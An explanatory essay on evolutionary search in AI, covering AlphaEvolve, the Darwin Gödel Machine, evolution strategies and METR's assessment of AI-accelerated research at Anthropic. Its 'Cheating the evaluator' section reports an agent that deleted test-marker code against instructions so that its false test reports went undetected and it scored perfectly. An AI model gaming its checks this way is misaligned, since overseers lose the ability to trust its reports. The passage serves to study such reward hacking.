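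The data-centre result is a short formula. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take another job, even if its processors are idle. Suppose that a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. The formula gives that machine the score:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If the job would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory on one machine, the score is −2.4. If it would use 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory on another, the score is −4.75. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher, and this keeps that machine's free memory and processor capacity in balance. Google's engineers tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after they introduced it confirmed the simulator's results. The reality gap was small because the simulator only had to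 model jobs and machines, not friction or chemistry.

The faster matrix program shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the original program must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. The search did save engineers work, taking days instead of several months.

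The circuit result is the least impressive of the five. AlphaEvolve found a simple change to the circuit's description, but the software that later turns such descriptions into chip layouts found the same saving independently.

### Wider use in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, calls one of AlphaEvolve's circuits counterintuitive but so efficient that Google built it into the new chips. If Dean means the circuit from 2025, other software had already found the same saving. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

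According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chip-making company Substrate used it to run its lithography simulations several times as fast. In July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any Google Cloud customer could use it.

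*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Competitors therefore do not need to buy evolutionary search, and an organization that gains a lead from it may find that lead hard to keep.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve helped lower the best upper bound on ω, the number that describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. The exact value of ω is unknown. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU and started from the best solution its parent had found, so programs inherited their parents' results as well as their code. A separate program then checked the bound with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

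### A coding agent that rewrites itself

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, Boudry's main example of domesticated AI, improves its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

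The search began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an agent from its archive. Another model read the records of that agent's failures and proposed one improvement, which the agent then added to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code. The language model stayed fixed while the tools and instructions around it evolved.

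An agent that solved a share a of the test problems and already had n working offspring was chosen with a probability proportional to:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

For example, an agent that solved 50% of tasks and had four offspring would have a weight of 0.10, while one that solved 30% and had no offspring would have a weight of 0.12. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce something useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, similar to the temporary losses before EQU evolved in Avida.

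The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Ordinary coding agents have since far surpassed both results, which are now useful mainly for showing how much the method added to the models of the time. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

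One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced fewer than six new agents a day, whereas Hendrycks imagined thousands of edits an hour. Copying the code took almost no time, but most new agents had to attempt 60 programming problems, and the most promising attempted 200.

The system could not change its own rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. Later projects have worked on these rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

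### Cheating the evaluator

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run any test. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real test, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a test.

One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, without solving the problem. It removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the evaluator could no longer detect the false reports. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents cheated more often when it was visible.

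AlphaEvolve also depends on its evaluator, which takes people a lot of work to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. Although the search was automatic, the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions.

Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments, because an evaluator must score each candidate automatically. A robotic laboratory could do some of those experiments, but each round of the search would take as long as the experiments themselves.

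### Why thousands of attempts can replace millions

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from language models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions from smaller models. Avida, which mutated programs at random, tested an average of 12.2 million programs per population on a much simpler task.

Language models need fewer attempts than random mutation because they can write a whole working passage of code at once, while mutation needs an enormous search or a chain of useful intermediate steps. In AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication, one change replaced a standard training method with a well-known variant. If one suggestion in 100 is an improvement, 15 successive improvements take about 1,500 suggestions, which is consistent with the thousands that AlphaEvolve needs. Much of the reduction comes from techniques that people had already invented and written about,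 just as ESM3 relied on proteins that natural selection had tested.

Selection still matters. Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results from the same amount of computing when they kept giving the model the original program instead of improved ones.

A search that needs fewer attempts is not always faster, because each test can take a long time. If testing a candidate takes 100 hours on one machine, 15 successive improvements take at least 1,500 hours, or about two months. As with the robots that evolve enzymes, testing more candidates at once does not reduce this minimum, but engineers can sometimes reduce it by dividing a single test among many machines.

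### Selection and gradient descent

Selection uses only the candidates' scores, while gradient descent follows the directions that backpropagation calculates. If L is the network's error, w its weights and η the learning rate, each step is:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

The gradient, ∇L, lists how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. Backpropagation calculates the whole list with about as much computation as running the network a few times, even if there are a billion weights. Measuring the effect of each weight by changing them one at a time would take a billion runs.

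Evolution strategies are a compromise between the two. The computer makes N copies of a model, adds a small random change σε<sub>n</sub> to the weights θ of each copy, measures each copy's reward R, and moves the original towards the changes that did well:

new θ = θ + (α/Nσ) Σ R(θ + σε<sub>n</sub>) ε<sub>n</sub>

Here σ sets the size of the random changes and α the size of the step. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that this approximates a gradient without backpropagation. For small changes, the reward is roughly:

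R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ(g · ε)

where g is the true gradient of the reward. After multiplying by ε and averaging over many copies, the first term cancels, because each random change is as likely to be positive as negative. The second gives σg, because the changes to different weights are independent.

With few copies, the average is very inaccurate. Even after one removes the first term by subtracting R(θ), the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about:

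√(N / (N + d + 1))

for a model with d weights. A cosine of 1 means the right direction, and 0 means a right angle to it. With a thousand copies of a model that has a billion weights, the cosine is about 0.001, so nearly all of the movement is in directions that have nothing to do with the gradient.

The method has nonetheless worked on large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights. It outperformed established versions of reinforcement learning on several measures, including how well it handled rewards that came only after many steps. It was also less likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

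Evolutionary search probably works on these models because they had already learned language by gradient descent, so many small changes to the weights could improve them. Training a model from scratch this way is harder, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it requires very large populations.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model this way can make it lose earlier abilities. The paper points out that Qiu and colleagues had relied heavily on one dataset and had not thoroughly analysed how models deteriorate as training continues.

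Evolution strategies are most useful when nobody can calculate a gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained models to judge whether they knew an answer. The score depended on how a model's answer to one question compared with its reply to a separate question about its own knowledge. Standard backpropagation cannot work across two separate inputs, but evolution strategies can because they need only the final score.

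Researchers can also combine evolutionary search with gradient descent. In the search for faster matrix multiplication, selection improved a program that used gradient descent. With today's large models, researchers use evolutionary search mainly to improve the surrounding code, not the models' weights.

### Search in hours, chips in months

Engineers can use a better program as soon as it passes its tests, but they can use a better circuit only once it is built into a new chip. Novikov and colleagues write that designing a chip often takes years, and that skilled engineers need months to improve the description of its circuits. Evolutionary search can shorten that part of the work, but a company still has to finish and check the rest of the design and have a factory make the chip.

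Suppose a company's engineers need three months to improve a circuit, and the other steps take 12 months. If a search does the engineers' part in ten hours, the cycle shrinks from 15 months to 12 months and ten hours, so the company completes cycles about 1.25 times as fast. A search a thousand times faster would save less than another ten hours.

In five years and about two days, the company could complete five generations of chips instead of four. If each chip were 1.5 times as fast as the last, the difference would be:

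1.5<sup>5</sup> = 7.6 times the original speed, instead of 1.5<sup>4</sup> = 5.1 times

That gain is substantial, but far smaller than the speed-up of the search. In 12 months, the same company could run 876 ten-hour searches for better software and use each result immediately, although good ideas would become harder to find.

Companies can also start a new design before the previous chip is finished, so new chips may appear more often than once a year. But engineers must then design the next chip without measurements from the previous one. AI may shorten the other steps too, as Substrate's faster simulations suggest, but the factory still needs time to process the wafers.

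### One-off and compounding gains

The scheduling formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power every day, but it will not recover more next year unless someone improves it. One can compare this with the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, that spending grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. At that rate, growth of 0.7% takes:

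365 × ln 1.007 / ln 10 ≈ 1.1 days

The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time equals about a day and a half of growth. Both savings are valuable to Google because they apply to an enormous amount of computing, but neither changes the overall pace of AI much.

A gain compounds if it helps to produce the next one. Suppose that a 1% improvement leads to further improvements worth k times as much, which lead to others worth k² times as much, and so on. The total is:

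1% × (1 + k + k² + …) = 1% / (1 − k)

If a first gain of 1% leads to a second gain k times as large, and so on, the total is only 1.1% with k = 0.1 and 10% with k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else limits them, such as the supply of chips. Gemini completed a loop of this kind by writing the changes that shortened its own training. But a model that trains 1% faster does not write much better suggestions, so k was probably small.

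The Darwin Gödel Machine provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not use their new abilities to improve their successors. That version's progress soon slowed, while the full system kept improving and reached a higher score, which suggests that its gains compounded. However, the full system cost $22,000 a run and the other version about $10,000, so some of the difference may come from the additional computing. The fixed language model also limited how far the agents could improve.

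### The pace of research at Anthropic

Compounding matters more if AI speeds up all of AI research, not just one program. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

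On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 times the earlier one

METR acknowledges that the 80% figure is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR gives those informal polls very little weight. Staff who write code faster may also still have to wait for experiments.

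People still direct the research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own measurements for August 2026. In 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, Claude could complete most of the task from a general instruction under human oversight. It was not fully autonomous in any area.

A pace of progress that has doubled once may not keep doubling. If it stayed at twice the old rate, three years would bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubled again in both the second and third years, the total would be 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but has little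 confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which researchers use mainly as an assistant. Its published findings do not credit evolutionary search with any of the acceleration. Some of those assistants may run such searches, but outsiders cannot tell how much the searches contribute. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.
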